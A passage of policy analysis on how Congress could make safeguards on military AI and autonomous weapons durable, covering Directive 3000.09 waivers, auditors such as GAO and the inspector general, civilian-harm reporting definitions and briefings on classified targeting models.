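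The 2015 interrogation law limits interrogators to techniques in the Army manual and requires regular reviews to ensure that the manual doesn't permit force or threats. The Defense Department can revise the manual but must publish any changes 30 days before they take effect. Directive 3000.09 is less protected against change, because the department can tell Congress about a change afterwards.

For autonomous weapons, Congress could ban a few uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and require the directive's senior review for the rest. The directive would cover matters that change with the technology, such as how long a drone may search for a target. Auditors would check a sample of approvals and attack logs against the law and the directive. Most of this could remain classified, but the directive and the number of waivers could be public.

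Congress has taken a small step in this direction by making the department report waivers of the directive's review. Before that, the department would not say whether it had granted any, according to Public Citizen's *A.I. Joe*.

The civilian-harm programme had all three parts and still lost most of its capacity, so having them does not guarantee that a safeguard will last. They were better at exposing the failure than at preventing it. The inspector general reported about 15 months after the proposals to cut the programme, whereas the public waited more than four years to hear about the wiretapping. This comparison somewhat overstates the inspectors' effectiveness, since much of the civilian-harm programme was unclassified and journalists were following it too.

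Part of the remedy is for the law to specify resources as well as duties. Congress could set a minimum staff for the testing office and withhold money for new autonomous weapons if staffing falls below it. GAO also asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on a faster purchasing track. Without that requirement, the services could buy an autonomous drone through the faster track and avoid some testing.

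Reporting duties need precise definitions. The department still publishes a count of civilian deaths, as the law requires, and acknowledged 153 for 2025. But that figure left out everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). A duty to report "AI-related incidents" would give officials similar discretion over what to count unless the statute specified whether the term covers cases in which a person approved a wrong target proposed by software.

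It also matters whom the auditor works for. The inspector general's office kept criticising the department after Trump dismissed the office's head, but the next head has reason to be careful. GAO is better protected because it works for Congress and a president can't dismiss its head.

Neither auditor can make the department do anything, so the arrangement depends on legislators willing to use hearings and budgets. Those legislators must also be able to understand what they are told and discuss it with one another. Rockefeller could not consult staff or a lawyer about the wiretapping. A few senior members would find a secret briefing on a targeting model just as hard to assess on their own, so the law should require such reports to go to the full committees and to cleared staff with technical training.
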